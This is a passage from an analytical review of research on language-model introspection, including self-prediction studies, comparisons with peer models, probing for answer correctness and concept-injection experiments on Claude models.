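#### What an outsider can work out from the text

Some outsiders can do much better with a statistical method. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, runs a language model over a text to obtain its score for every possible token at each position. He then finds the temperature at which the actual tokens would have been most likely. At that temperature, their total score equals the expected total:

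Σ u_observed = Σ E[u | T]

Suppose every position has two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1. If a text contains the higher-scoring token at 88 of 100 positions, the estimated temperature is about 0.5, and at 66 positions it is about 1.5. In a text of ten tokens, the expected counts at those temperatures would be about nine and seven, and chance could easily reverse their order. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, but one short sentence may still provide too little evidence to estimate the temperature.

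Mikhaylovskiy used texts of 200 tokens from small and medium-sized models. When the same model generated the text and estimated the temperature, most estimates were close to the true setting, with systematic errors at the low and high ends. At very low temperatures, different settings can produce identical text, so nobody could tell them apart. A different model from the same family often worked nearly as well, as when Qwen3-8B estimated the temperature of Qwen3-4B. For some other pairs, the estimates had little or no correlation with the true temperature. Style slightly affected this method too. Estimates averaged 1.10 for human-written jokes and 0.92 for Python code.

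This method takes the outsider about one pass over the text. A model could in principle do something similar by detecting how unlikely its earlier tokens were given its own scores. That would use internal information and be a better method than judging whether a sentence sounds crazy. It still would not be introspection under the definition based on the amount of computation, because a third party with the same model could do the same calculation with as little computation.

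### An outsider who simply runs the model

Limiting the outsider to equal computation deals well with the objection that an outsider could derive everything about a model from its training data and noise. Retraining a model like Llama 70B takes about 90 billion times as much computation as one query, so a self-report can still count as introspection even if retraining would reveal the same information.

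This depends on how one counts computation done in advance. An outsider who retrained the model once could put any number of questions to the copy, and spread across 90 billion questions, the retraining would only double the computation per question. Song and colleagues do not specify whether the retraining counts. If it does, one could still reasonably exclude the original model's training from the computation behind its self-reports, because that model already exists and only the extra computation matters.

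But if the original model already exists, an outsider doesn't need to rebuild it and can simply give M1 the words "Early in 1931, the" and look at the second letter of the output. Binder and colleagues checked M1's predictions by running it, and they note that "one could simply run the model on that situation". They present this as a limit on the practical use of their tasks, not as a problem for their definition. It is a serious problem for a definition based on the amount of computation used. Song and colleagues don't discuss this case, so applying their definition to it goes beyond what they claim.

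Suppose the original prompt is 30 tokens long, the hypothetical question adds 25, and M1's direct answer takes 5. With the rule of thumb of 2 × parameters × tokens, the costs for Llama 70B are:

Self-prediction: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (30 + 25 + 1) ≈ 7.8 × 10¹² operations

Direct run: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (30 + 5) = 4.9 × 10¹² operations

The direct run takes less computation than self-prediction, and picking out the second letter adds almost none. It is also nearly always right at temperature 0, because a prediction is correct when it matches M1's direct output, whereas Llama's self-predictions were right 48.5% of the time. By this definition, the successful self-predictions in *Looking Inward* are not introspection. Including the fine-tuning would strengthen this conclusion, because training on 30,000 examples of 60 tokens each would require as much computation as nearly 100,000 of these self-predictions.

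Song and colleagues nevertheless cite *Looking Inward* in their conclusion as evidence of privileged self-access in larger, fine-tuned models. About seven months later, two of them, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), list it in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* among the evidence that models can introspect without explicit training for the task, although the models in *Looking Inward* did have such training.

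#### Can the definition accommodate self-prediction?

One way to avoid the conflict is to read "special knowledge of the situation" as ruling out access to M1. Song and colleagues do not explain the phrase. This reading would fit their treatment of *Looking Inward*, where GPT-4o had to predict Llama's behavior without running it. But it fits badly with their argument about temperature, where they explicitly allow the third party to prompt the model.

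Another way is to take the words "internal states" literally. The second letter of an output is a fact about behaviour, so the definition might not apply to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* finds the definition by Song and colleagues "more compelling" than the other two and makes a similar distinction. It would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states and call the results of Binder and colleagues self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation. This position is consistent, but it rules out the self-prediction results as introspection for a different reason.

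The definition needs to restrict the third party's access to M1 in any case. Otherwise, a third party could ask M1 to report on itself and read the reply, which takes the same computation as the self-report and is exactly as reliable, because it is the self-report. No self-report could then be more reliable than every process a third party can run with the same computation, so nothing could satisfy the definition, just as no fact that the weights determine can satisfy strict non-derivability.

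Amending the definition to exclude any process that relies on M1's report about itself would still allow an outsider to run M1 on the original prompt, since that relies only on M1's behaviour. The definition would have to exclude running M1 altogether to count the results in *Looking Inward* as introspection.

| What the outsider may do, at no more than the cost of the report | Gemini's estimate of its temperature from a sentence | Llama's prediction of the second letter of its answer |
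|---|---|---|
| Use other models and the existing text, but not run M1 | Not introspective if another reader judges the sentence as well | Introspective if no equally cheap predictor does as well |
| Also run M1, but not ask it about itself | Not introspective | Not introspective |
| Also ask M1 about itself | Not introspective | Not introspective, and nor is any other report |

The top row is probably closest to what people mean when they cite self-prediction as privileged access. But M1's advantage in that row comes mainly from a rule about who may use M1, and much less from the limit on computation.

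### Questions that are expensive to answer from outside

If the outsider may run M1, the limit on computation matters most when running M1 takes many more tokens than asking it for a prediction. Suppose the question is whether M1's review of a film would be positive. With a 20-token prompt and a 500-token review, running M1 takes 520 tokens. Asking for a one-token prediction takes about 46, again assuming 25 tokens for the hypothetical question. An outsider limited to 46 tokens could not finish the review, so an accurate prediction by M1 might count as introspection. However, the outsider could still generate roughly the first 25 tokens and judge the tone from those, so M1's prediction would have to be more reliable than that judgment.

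Models in *Looking Inward* could predict their short answers but mostly failed to predict their long ones. The equal-computation clause therefore gives them no credit for the predictions they could make, though it would give them credit for predicting long answers.

Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" To find this out directly, an outsider has to get M1's answer, challenge it, and get a second answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, scored 76.5%. So Llama had no advantage here even over an outsider that could not run it, though GPT-4o may have used more computation per question.

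Reports of answer frequencies would fit the definition better. If Grok could correctly state in a single reply how often it would name the octopus as its favourite animal, an outsider might need a few hundred conversations to estimate the frequency as accurately. *Looking Inward* includes a calibration test, but M1 didn't use less computation than an outsider would need. The researchers sampled its predictions 20 times for each prompt, and an outsider could have sampled its actual answers as many times for about the same computation.

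Lasting preferences are similar. *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models reported how heavily they weighted five attributes of, for example, a flat or a refrigerator when choosing between options. An observer could estimate the weights by watching the model choose, so the paper concludes that the model has no privileged access compared with an observer who may sample its choices, which it says is the kind of observer Song and colleagues have in mind. But their definition also limits the observer's computation, and therefore how many choices the observer may sample. Estimating five weights with any precision probably takes dozens of choices, while the model can report them in one reply. The report might therefore count as introspection under their definition, even though an observer who sampled more choices would know the weights better than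 the model does.

The clause is easier to use for rejecting a claim of introspection than for confirming one, because a single outsider that does as well with no more computation is enough to refute the claim. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple linear classifier did as well as the models when given only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. It used far less computation, so the models' predictions do not count as introspection. To confirm that a report is introspective, researchers would have to show that every outside process using no more computation than the model does worse.

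Aoki and colleagues draw on Song and colleagues but drop the clause about computation. In their definition, a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, and the model can access it because its internal states encode it. This excludes an outsider who runs M1, with no need to calculate how much computation anyone uses.

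The researchers also applied the definition to a test of control rather than reporting. Four models had to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score. The researchers computed the score from the models' activations and did not tell the models the rule. In one version, the score measured how positive the activations were. Positivity rose over the turns, but it also rose when the scores were random. Across all the tests, any effect of the feedback was small and inconsistent.

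Aoki and colleagues reason that an observer could not tell from the visible text which feature they were scoring, because the text never changed. This holds only if the observer has no copy of the model. The weights of all four models are public, so anyone could feed the same conversation to a copy, record its activations, and look for features that rise and fall with the scores. The definition forbids this by limiting the observer to the texts, but it does not specify which other models the observer may use to interpret them. Running another model, trained on the same data as M1 but from a different random seed, may reveal much of what running M1 would.

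## Comparing a model with its close relatives and peers

A model trained in the same way as M1, on the same text but from a different random seed, has no access to M1's internal states. It will still often predict M1 correctly, because it would respond the same way itself. Comparing M1 with such a model is therefore, in one respect, a stricter test than comparing it with the stronger model that Binder and colleagues ask for. GPT-4o may fail to predict Llama because OpenAI trained it on different text, whereas a second Llama trained from a different seed would not have that disadvantage. If the second Llama predicted the first as well as the first predicts itself, their shared training would be enough to explain the first one's success.

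The comparison becomes uninformative if the twin is too similar. Suppose M1 always knows what it would answer, and its twin, when asked about M1, gives the answer it would give itself. M1 is right every time, and the twin is right whenever the two agree:

largest possible gap = 100% − rate of agreement

If two models agree on 53% of questions, M1's advantage could be as large as 47 points, but if they agree on 95%, even perfect self-knowledge could give M1 an advantage of only 5 points. An advantage over a close relative is more convincing but harder to detect, so researchers need questions on which the two models differ.

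### Grammar and word prediction in 21 models

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald compared language models with others that were nearly identical, more distantly related or unrelated to them. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, without fine-tuning them. All three researchers also co-wrote the definition based on the amount of computation required.

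Their first subject was grammar. For a pair of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", they measured which one the model gives a higher probability:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

If the first sentence is 20 times as probable as the second, ΔDirect is about 3. They then asked the model in words, using eight prompts such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". For prompts that showed both sentences, they averaged over the two orders to cancel out any bias toward answering "1". If a model gives the number of the first sentence a probability of 80% and the other number 20%, in both orders, its ΔMeta is about 1.4.

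If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, the researchers calculated how closely A's ΔMeta correlates with B's ΔDirect across the sentence pairs. To distinguish self-access from similarity between models, they also measured how alike A and B are in two ways. First, they sorted the model pairs into five types: a model and itself, two versions from different random seeds, the base and chat versions of one model, two other models from the same family, and two unrelated models. Second, they correlated the two models' direct scores, which doesn't depend on prompts or on knowing how the models were made.

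The researchers started with 1,048 sentence pairs, drawn from the standard BLiMP collection and examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The models did well at grammar by both methods, so they could evidently understand the questions. But a model's answers and its probabilities matched poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, and the correlations never exceeded 0.25 even within a single model. Of the five types of model pair, only unrelated models had a significantly lower correlation than a model paired with itself, and the difference was 0.03.

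The main analysis was a regression that takes similarity into account:

r(Meta_A, Direct_B) = a + b · r(Direct_A, Direct_B) + c

Here c depends on the type of pair and is 0 for a model paired with itself. If models had access to their own probabilities, c would be negative for every other type. The researchers found that b was 0.10, so similarity mattered. But c was +0.05 for unrelated models and for models of the same family, and did not differ significantly from 0 for seed variants or for base and chat versions. After accounting for similarity, a model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than expected, and if anything slightly worse.

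The positive values probably don't mean that a model's answers reflect other models' probabilities better than its own. A model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, so its expected score comes from extending a straight line fitted mostly to less similar pairs, and the true relationship may not be straight. The seed variants avoid this problem because their direct scores were almost perfectly correlated. They are as closely matched as the argument requires, and a model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than those of its seed variant. However, only OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion weights came in several seeds, and none of these had the fine-tuning that makes a model good at answering questions.

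The second experiment used word prediction, which might require a less sophisticated form of introspection. The models had to choose between two words to continue a text. Each of the four sets of texts had 1,000 items: Wikipedia, news published after most of the models' training data ended, grammatical nonsense, and random strings of words. In the last two sets neither word is correct, so two models are less likely to agree unless they are alike. In all four sets, similar models had similar scores, and a model had no additional advantage when compared with itself. Restricting the analysis to the largest models did not change this in either experiment.

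Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger commercial models might do better. The prompts also ask about English, as in "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", so a model that could read its own probabilities perfectly might still answer from the rules in grammar books, and arguably should. Linguists who put such questions to people assume that speakers consult their own reactions. The experiment is good evidence against assuming the same of these models, but weaker evidence that a model would fail if asked explicitly about itself, as in Binder and colleagues' work.

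### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reach the opposite conclusion. The π in the title is the standard symbol for a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it produces the word a after the text s. They define policy introspection as the ability to form "accurate, decision-relevant beliefs about one's own policy function". More formally, a model is f-introspective if it can compute some property f of its policy directly and with high accuracy. The model has to answer without written reasoning, as in the experiments by Binder and colleagues.

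This definition does not mention an outsider or the source of the knowledge. A model would qualify if it correctly reported that it refuses to give medical advice, even if it had learned this from its training data. The outsider appears only in the experiments, where the researchers treat a model's advantage over other models as a sign that its knowledge is genuine.

Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

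- The model names a particular word of the reply it would give to a prompt, such as the second or third.
- The model predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two options in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step.
- The model sees one of its own replies and picks the question that produced it from several paraphrases.
- The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

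The researchers chose open-ended tasks on which models give different answers. For example, they generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly enough. They then compared each model's score on its own behaviour with the other models' average score on that behaviour. Models generally scored higher on their own behaviour (p = 0.021). The researchers give the margin only in a chart.

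The table of scores suggests that the advantage of self-prediction may be small. It lists ten models and an unexplained row called "Self Introspection". This row is not the average of the other ten, so the ten may be scores for predicting models in general, and the extra row may be the average score of models predicting themselves. If so, self-prediction scores 64.2% overall, while the ten models average 63.4%. Self-prediction is ahead by about 6 points on the dilemmas and 2 points on the words, but behind by about 4 points on the paraphrases and 1 point on the clues. Five of the ten models also have higher overall scores than the self-prediction row.

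Even a large margin would be hard to interpret, because Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity between models. They gave the other models no training on the target's behaviour. Without it, a model can do little except predict what it would do itself or what models usually do, and the researchers had selected tasks on which models respond differently. Any model that responds to the embedded prompt and then extracts the second word would therefore beat its peers at predicting its own response. Comparing a model with the average of its peers also hides the result for the peer most like it. Before the comparisons, the researchers had measured the similarity between the two closest responses among eleven models. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction in a numerical representation of meaning, ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across the tasks. For many items, then,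 some peer may have responded much as the target did.

One result from Naphade and colleagues does not involve a comparison with peers. They compared three sets of probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave for the dilemmas: after reasoning, immediately, and when asked to predict how its reasoning would come out. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned probabilities than the immediate answers were. The model may know something about its own future reasoning, or it may simply be giving a better quick answer to the dilemma. The researchers' study of Qwen3-32B fits the second possibility at least as well. At layer 60, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, and copying this attention pattern into the immediate answer produced 23.9% of the change in its preference. The researchers conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of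 the dilemma. If so, the model may be thinking harder about the dilemma rather than about itself, and a peer given the same prompt might predict the outcome just as well.

#### Learning to predict a word without practice

They also tested whether a model can learn to predict itself without training on self-prediction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be one of 50 random labels. Afterwards, with its answers restricted to those labels, the model could correctly answer questions like "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in training.

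This is introspection under the definition by Naphade and colleagues, because the model has an accurate belief about its policy, but not under the definition by Binder and colleagues, because anyone who read the 500 examples could look up the label. The restriction to 50 labels also makes a simple explanation more likely. Training had taught the model to produce a certain label after a certain question, and the test allowed only labels, so the model could be right about its first word by ignoring the request for a prediction and producing the label it had learned.

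### Outsiders that see only the input

An outsider can be something simpler than a language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel use linear classifiers as outsiders to re-examine two experiments in which models predicted labels based on their own activations.

In the first study, Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each labeled 0 or 1. They computed the labels from the model's activations in two ways. One was to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to detect ethical violations, and label the sentences by its output. The other was to use the direction in which the activations varied most. After seeing enough examples, Llama could label new sentences, and the researchers took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

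A label may come from the activations and still be obvious from the sentence. A probe for ethical violations mostly separates kind acts from unkind ones, which a reader can do too. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel randomly shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still picked out a direction in the activations, but the direction no longer had an obvious meaning. A model that could read its activations could in principle have learned it anyway. Llama's accuracy fell to nearly that of always giving the more common label. For the other method, classifiers given only the input embeddings did at least as well as the model.

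The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave a model prompts that contradicted what it had learned, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The experiment divided the model's activations into three groups by how strongly they represented one of the two answers, and the model had to predict which group its activations fell into. For the strength of the learned answer, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A classifier that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", with no indication of a conflict, was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

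The comparison shows that the models' success can be explained without access to their activations, so these results cannot establish privileged access. It doesn't prove that the models relied on the words, and it somewhat favours the classifiers, which could learn from 450 examples while the models had 30 in their prompts.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel would not count privileged access as sufficient for introspection. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of another internal representation. A model uses its internal states when it judges whether a film review is positive, but nobody would say that it is introspecting on them. An alarm that goes off whenever the activations exceed a threshold would also detect interference without representing it as interference. They illustrate this with a test in which researchers add a vector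 for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Someone reading only the text could not detect the change, so the test satisfies privileged access by design. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B noticed some of these changes and raised few false alarms. But they also reported a change when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept, which suggests that they were detecting anomalies in general.

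Aoki and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of another part of the study by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models had to control their activations by writing a sentence that imitated one of the labels. A model that writes a sentence about helping people will have activations typical of moral behaviour, whether or not it can control them directly. An observer could work out the target from the texts, so the task does not require strict privileged access.

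Aoki and colleagues' own experiment removes the clue in the text by having the model repeat a fixed sentence and giving it a score computed from its activations. They tested four models on sentences chosen for sentiment, morality or truth, at five depths in the network, and measured both the activations and the model's own description of the sentence. Of the 120 combinations, 45 showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction, including 24 of 40 for sentiment but only 8 of 40 for truth. Qwen3-8B showed such an effect in 19 of 30 combinations, compared with 6 of 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B. All the effects were small, under half a standard deviation for the activations. This many significant results are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they fall well short of reliable control. Aoki and colleagues intend success in their test to be sufficient evidence of privileged access,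 so failure does not prove that models lack it.

### Knowing whether an answer will be right

Much of the recent work on close comparisons tests something more practical, whether a model can predict if its answer to a question will be correct. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found small and mixed signs of this kind of self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) covers five model families, with models of 3 to 72 billion weights, and finds no systematic advantage when a model predicts its own correctness. To check whether training had hidden such an advantage, the paper also compares untrained models, with each predicting its own correctness and that of several others. Models were not consistently better at predicting their own.

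*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a model with its peers can miss real self-knowledge because models tend to get the same questions right. In its data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. So if Gemma's activations predict whether Gemma will answer correctly, they also largely predict whether Llama will.

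Researchers trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own activations as it read the question, and the others used the activations of different models reading the same question. The targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On the full question sets, the probes on other models did about as well as the target's own probe in mathematics. On factual questions, they did so for two of the three targets. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the target's own probe had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in all nine combinations of target and dataset, but it still had none in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a stored fact.

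Looking only at questions where the models disagree may exaggerate the advantage. The researchers trained the probes on all questions, where Gemma and Llama usually succeed or fail together. A probe on Gemma that has learned this pattern will be wrong whenever the two disagree. However, the same procedure produced no advantage on mathematical questions, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Because the advantage was measured with trained probes, it is evidence that Llama's activations contain information about Llama's own memory that other models' activations lack, but not that Llama can report this information.

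Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, look at what a model learns when someone trains it for this purpose. They trained ten models of modest size to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between estimates and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, though the untrained models stated a number and the trained ones used a probe. The researchers compared two things that the estimates might track. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is how far the model concentrates on any one option:

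consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's answers, and M is the number of options. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88.

On arithmetic questions close to those in training, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics that it had not trained on, they correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was confident about many questions that it reliably got wrong. Most of the other models showed the same pattern.

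Yax and colleagues did not test an outsider, but their distinction is useful for choosing one. Another model could learn from the training examples whether this model is good at a familiar kind of sum. How firmly this model settles on one answer to a new medical question is a better candidate for self-knowledge, because it depends more on the particular model. An outsider may still be able to predict it in part, since most models probably give varied answers to an obscure question. The training also leaves the models unable to answer the questions at all, so in effect a close relative of each model is predicting the original.

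### Where the results conflict

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, groups several of these lines of work under the "privileged access hypothesis", the idea that a model can interpret itself better than outsiders can because it has access to internal information they cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. The relevant experiments differ in what the model must know, whether it has had training, and who the outsider is.

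In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how a change in the prompt would affect an answer. They trained one version of each model on data about itself and another on the data about the other model. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted how often they would show various kinds of behaviour. When the models had a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with the truth, but a single outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal features, and the effects of changing their activations or removing parts of their input, did so better than other models could,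 even more capable ones.

| Work | What the model had to know | Training for the task | Outsider | Advantage with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of its short outputs | Yes | Another large model | Mostly |
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Its features and their causes and effects | Yes | Other models, some more capable | Yes |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Effects of changing the prompt | Yes | A model of the same size from another company | No |
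| *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* | Its probabilities for sentences and words | No | Models from near-twins to strangers | No |
| Naphade and colleagues | Its words, choices, prompts and clues | No | Average of its peers | Yes, on average |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Reasons for its behaviour | No | Models from other families | Yes |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | How often it behaves in certain ways | No | One analyst with the same record | No |
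| *Generalized Correctness Models* | Whether its answer is correct | With and without | Models of various families and sizes | No |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether its answer is correct | Probe on its activations | Probes on other models | Only for facts, where models disagree |

Positive and negative results both appear with and without training, so training alone does not explain the difference. The kind of fact a model is asked to predict seems to matter more. Binder and colleagues found a large advantage for short outputs but none when a model had to predict whether it would change its answer under challenge. *Would this change your answer?* also tests predictions about changed answers and finds no advantage, so the two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Similarly, a question's difficulty depends mostly on the question rather than the model, which would explain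 why peers predict correctness so well.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Strangers to Themselves* conflict more sharply. In the first, one model tries to predict a target model's behaviour with the help of an explanation, and explanations by the target help more than those by other models, including stronger ones. Part of this advantage might come from the target's private reasoning text, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, showed the advantage too. The second study finds that an outsider makes better use of a model's record than the model does. Both could be right if a model's account of a particular answer contains information that its estimate of its general habits does not. The target's explanation may also help for the same reason that a near-twin does, because the same training shaped both the explanation and the behaviour being predicted.

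In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, models explained other models better the more similar the two were, and Song, Hu and Mahowald found a similar pattern for answers about language. The two studies differ on whether a model has any advantage on itself beyond what similarity explains. The self-advantage in the first study might be an effect of similarity, since every model resembles itself most, and the correlation doesn't settle whether it is.

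No study in the table combines the strengths of the others. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned unrelated models to predict themselves and each other. Researchers could do the same with two models that differ only by seed, then examine the questions on which the two behave differently. If each model still predicted itself better, shared training could not be the reason, because the two would share all of it except the random seed and the last round of examples. Each model might still be just answering the embedded question and extracting a letter from the result.

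## Reports of internal states planted after training

Comparisons between models leave some doubt because the outside model may fail because its training differed from M1's, or succeed because it happens to resemble M1. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses no outside model. Lindsey changes a model's internal state after training and then asks the model about it, so he already knows the right answer.

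His definition concerns the state that a report describes and what caused the report. It mentions neither training data nor other models. A model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy. The description is true. A model fails if it claims knowledge it doesn't have, or misdescribes how it did a calculation.
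2. Grounding. The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model may truthfully call itself a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but it may do so only because developers trained it to, without inspecting anything.
3. Internality. The state does not influence the description by way of text the model has already written. A jailbroken model, meaning one that a user has manipulated into ignoring its rules, might realise this from its own odd replies. That would be useful, but Lindsey would not count it.
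4. Metacognitive representation. The model registers the state as a state of its own before or while describing it, instead of just translating the state into words.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it output the word "love". The model might begin with "I am thinking about", a natural response to the question, and then output "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true and the model's internal state caused it, but the model had not registered anything about itself before it output the word.

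Lindsey instead asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because stimulation that favours the word "love" does not obviously favour "yes". If the model answers "yes" with the stimulation and "no" without it, an intermediate step must have turned the state into a judgement about that state. Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he does not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

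The grounding criterion resembles Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition, and the internality criterion rules out cases like Gemini guessing its temperature from a sentence about elephants. Unlike the definitions that compare M1 with an outsider, this definition counts a model as introspecting even if every training run would produce the state it reports, or a bystander could easily guess it.

### Concept injection

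Lindsey's main experiment uses a technique called concept injection. For the concept of bread, it works as follows:

1. He gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before the reply begins.
2. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average from the activations for "bread". The result is a vector, v, that stands for whatever is particular to bread.
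3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, he adds the vector to its activations at the same layer. If h is the original activations and α the strength of the injection, the new activations are h′ = h + αv.
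5. Another model grades the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, affirm an injected thought, name the right concept, and affirm the thought before mentioning the concept.

The order matters because once the word "bread" is in the reply, the model could infer the injection from that text. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 started to deny detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-denial, called this odd, and then reported the injection. Lindsey counts such cases as failures.

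He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, on 50 randomly chosen words. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a false-alarm rate of 3% would get through 100 trials without an error about 5% of the time, so the actual rate is probably below 3%. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do much better or worse.

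Lindsey tested whether the injection just makes the model more likely to answer "yes". He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. He also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. In another version of the prompt, he invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

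Another of his experiments tests whether models consult their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He shows the model a sentence, asks what word comes to mind, and inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When he asks whether it meant to say that, the model usually calls it an accident. If he also injects the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often says it intended the word, and makes up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply has no such effect. The text is identical in all these cases, so the model's judgement about its intention must depend partly on its activations before the word appeared.

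This method makes the accuracy criterion hard to apply, because the experimenter must know what the injected vector represents in the model to grade a report as true. Lindsey concedes that a vector may carry meanings he did not intend. When he injected concept vectors with their signs reversed, Opus 4.1 detected them about as often as ordinary ones, and its reports named such things as a mirror or Pennsylvania. Nobody knows what the opposite of "bread" should represent in a model, so nobody can grade these answers, although the model correctly reported that something had been injected.

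### Facts about behaviour and current states

Lindsey first objects that the definition of Binder and colleagues counts as introspection what a model infers from its own output. For example, the jailbroken model could not have learned from its training data that a particular user would manipulate it, but anyone else reading the conversation could notice the manipulation. The objection does not apply if the current context counts as training data, as it does in the appendix to the published version of *Looking Inward*.

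His other objection would still apply after that correction. The definition concerns facts, and those in the experiments have the form "If I were presented with scenario X, I would respond in manner Y". Such a fact is true of a model even when nobody is running it. For example, Llama's weights determine that it would complete "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". But the concept of bread can be active in a model only while the model is processing something. Lindsey therefore calls knowledge of how a model would respond self-modelling, not introspection. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia's condition that introspection concern the present or the very recent past.

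The distinction between answering a hypothetical question and reporting a current state is less sharp if models answer hypothetical questions by self-simulation. Llama would then compute "Kingdom" before answering "i", so its answer would depend on a state that exists at that moment and appears nowhere in the text. If the researchers had asked for the second letter of the word the phrase brings to mind, the same computation would have produced a report of a current state. Whether that report met Lindsey's fourth criterion would depend on whether Llama registered "Kingdom" as something it was thinking or merely used it to find the letter, which can't be determined from the wording of the question.

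The two definitions also disagree about models that describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, such as a model that calls itself risk-seeking after training on risky choices. Binder and colleagues' definition excludes such reports because others could infer the habit from the training examples. Lindsey's criteria depend instead on how the model knows about the habit, and he thinks it must be using its access to its own internals. He cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model learned the risky behaviour through a single added vector and could still describe it, and he suggests the mechanism may resemble the ones in his own experiments.

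### Why planting a state is not enough

A state that an experimenter plants after training cannot be in the training data. Suppose Lindsey picks one of his 50 words at random. For someone who knows the data D and the training noise s, the uncertainty about his choice is

H(word | D, s) = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits

The injection, like the sampling temperature, is not in the weights, so even an exact copy of the model would give no information about which word Lindsey would choose.

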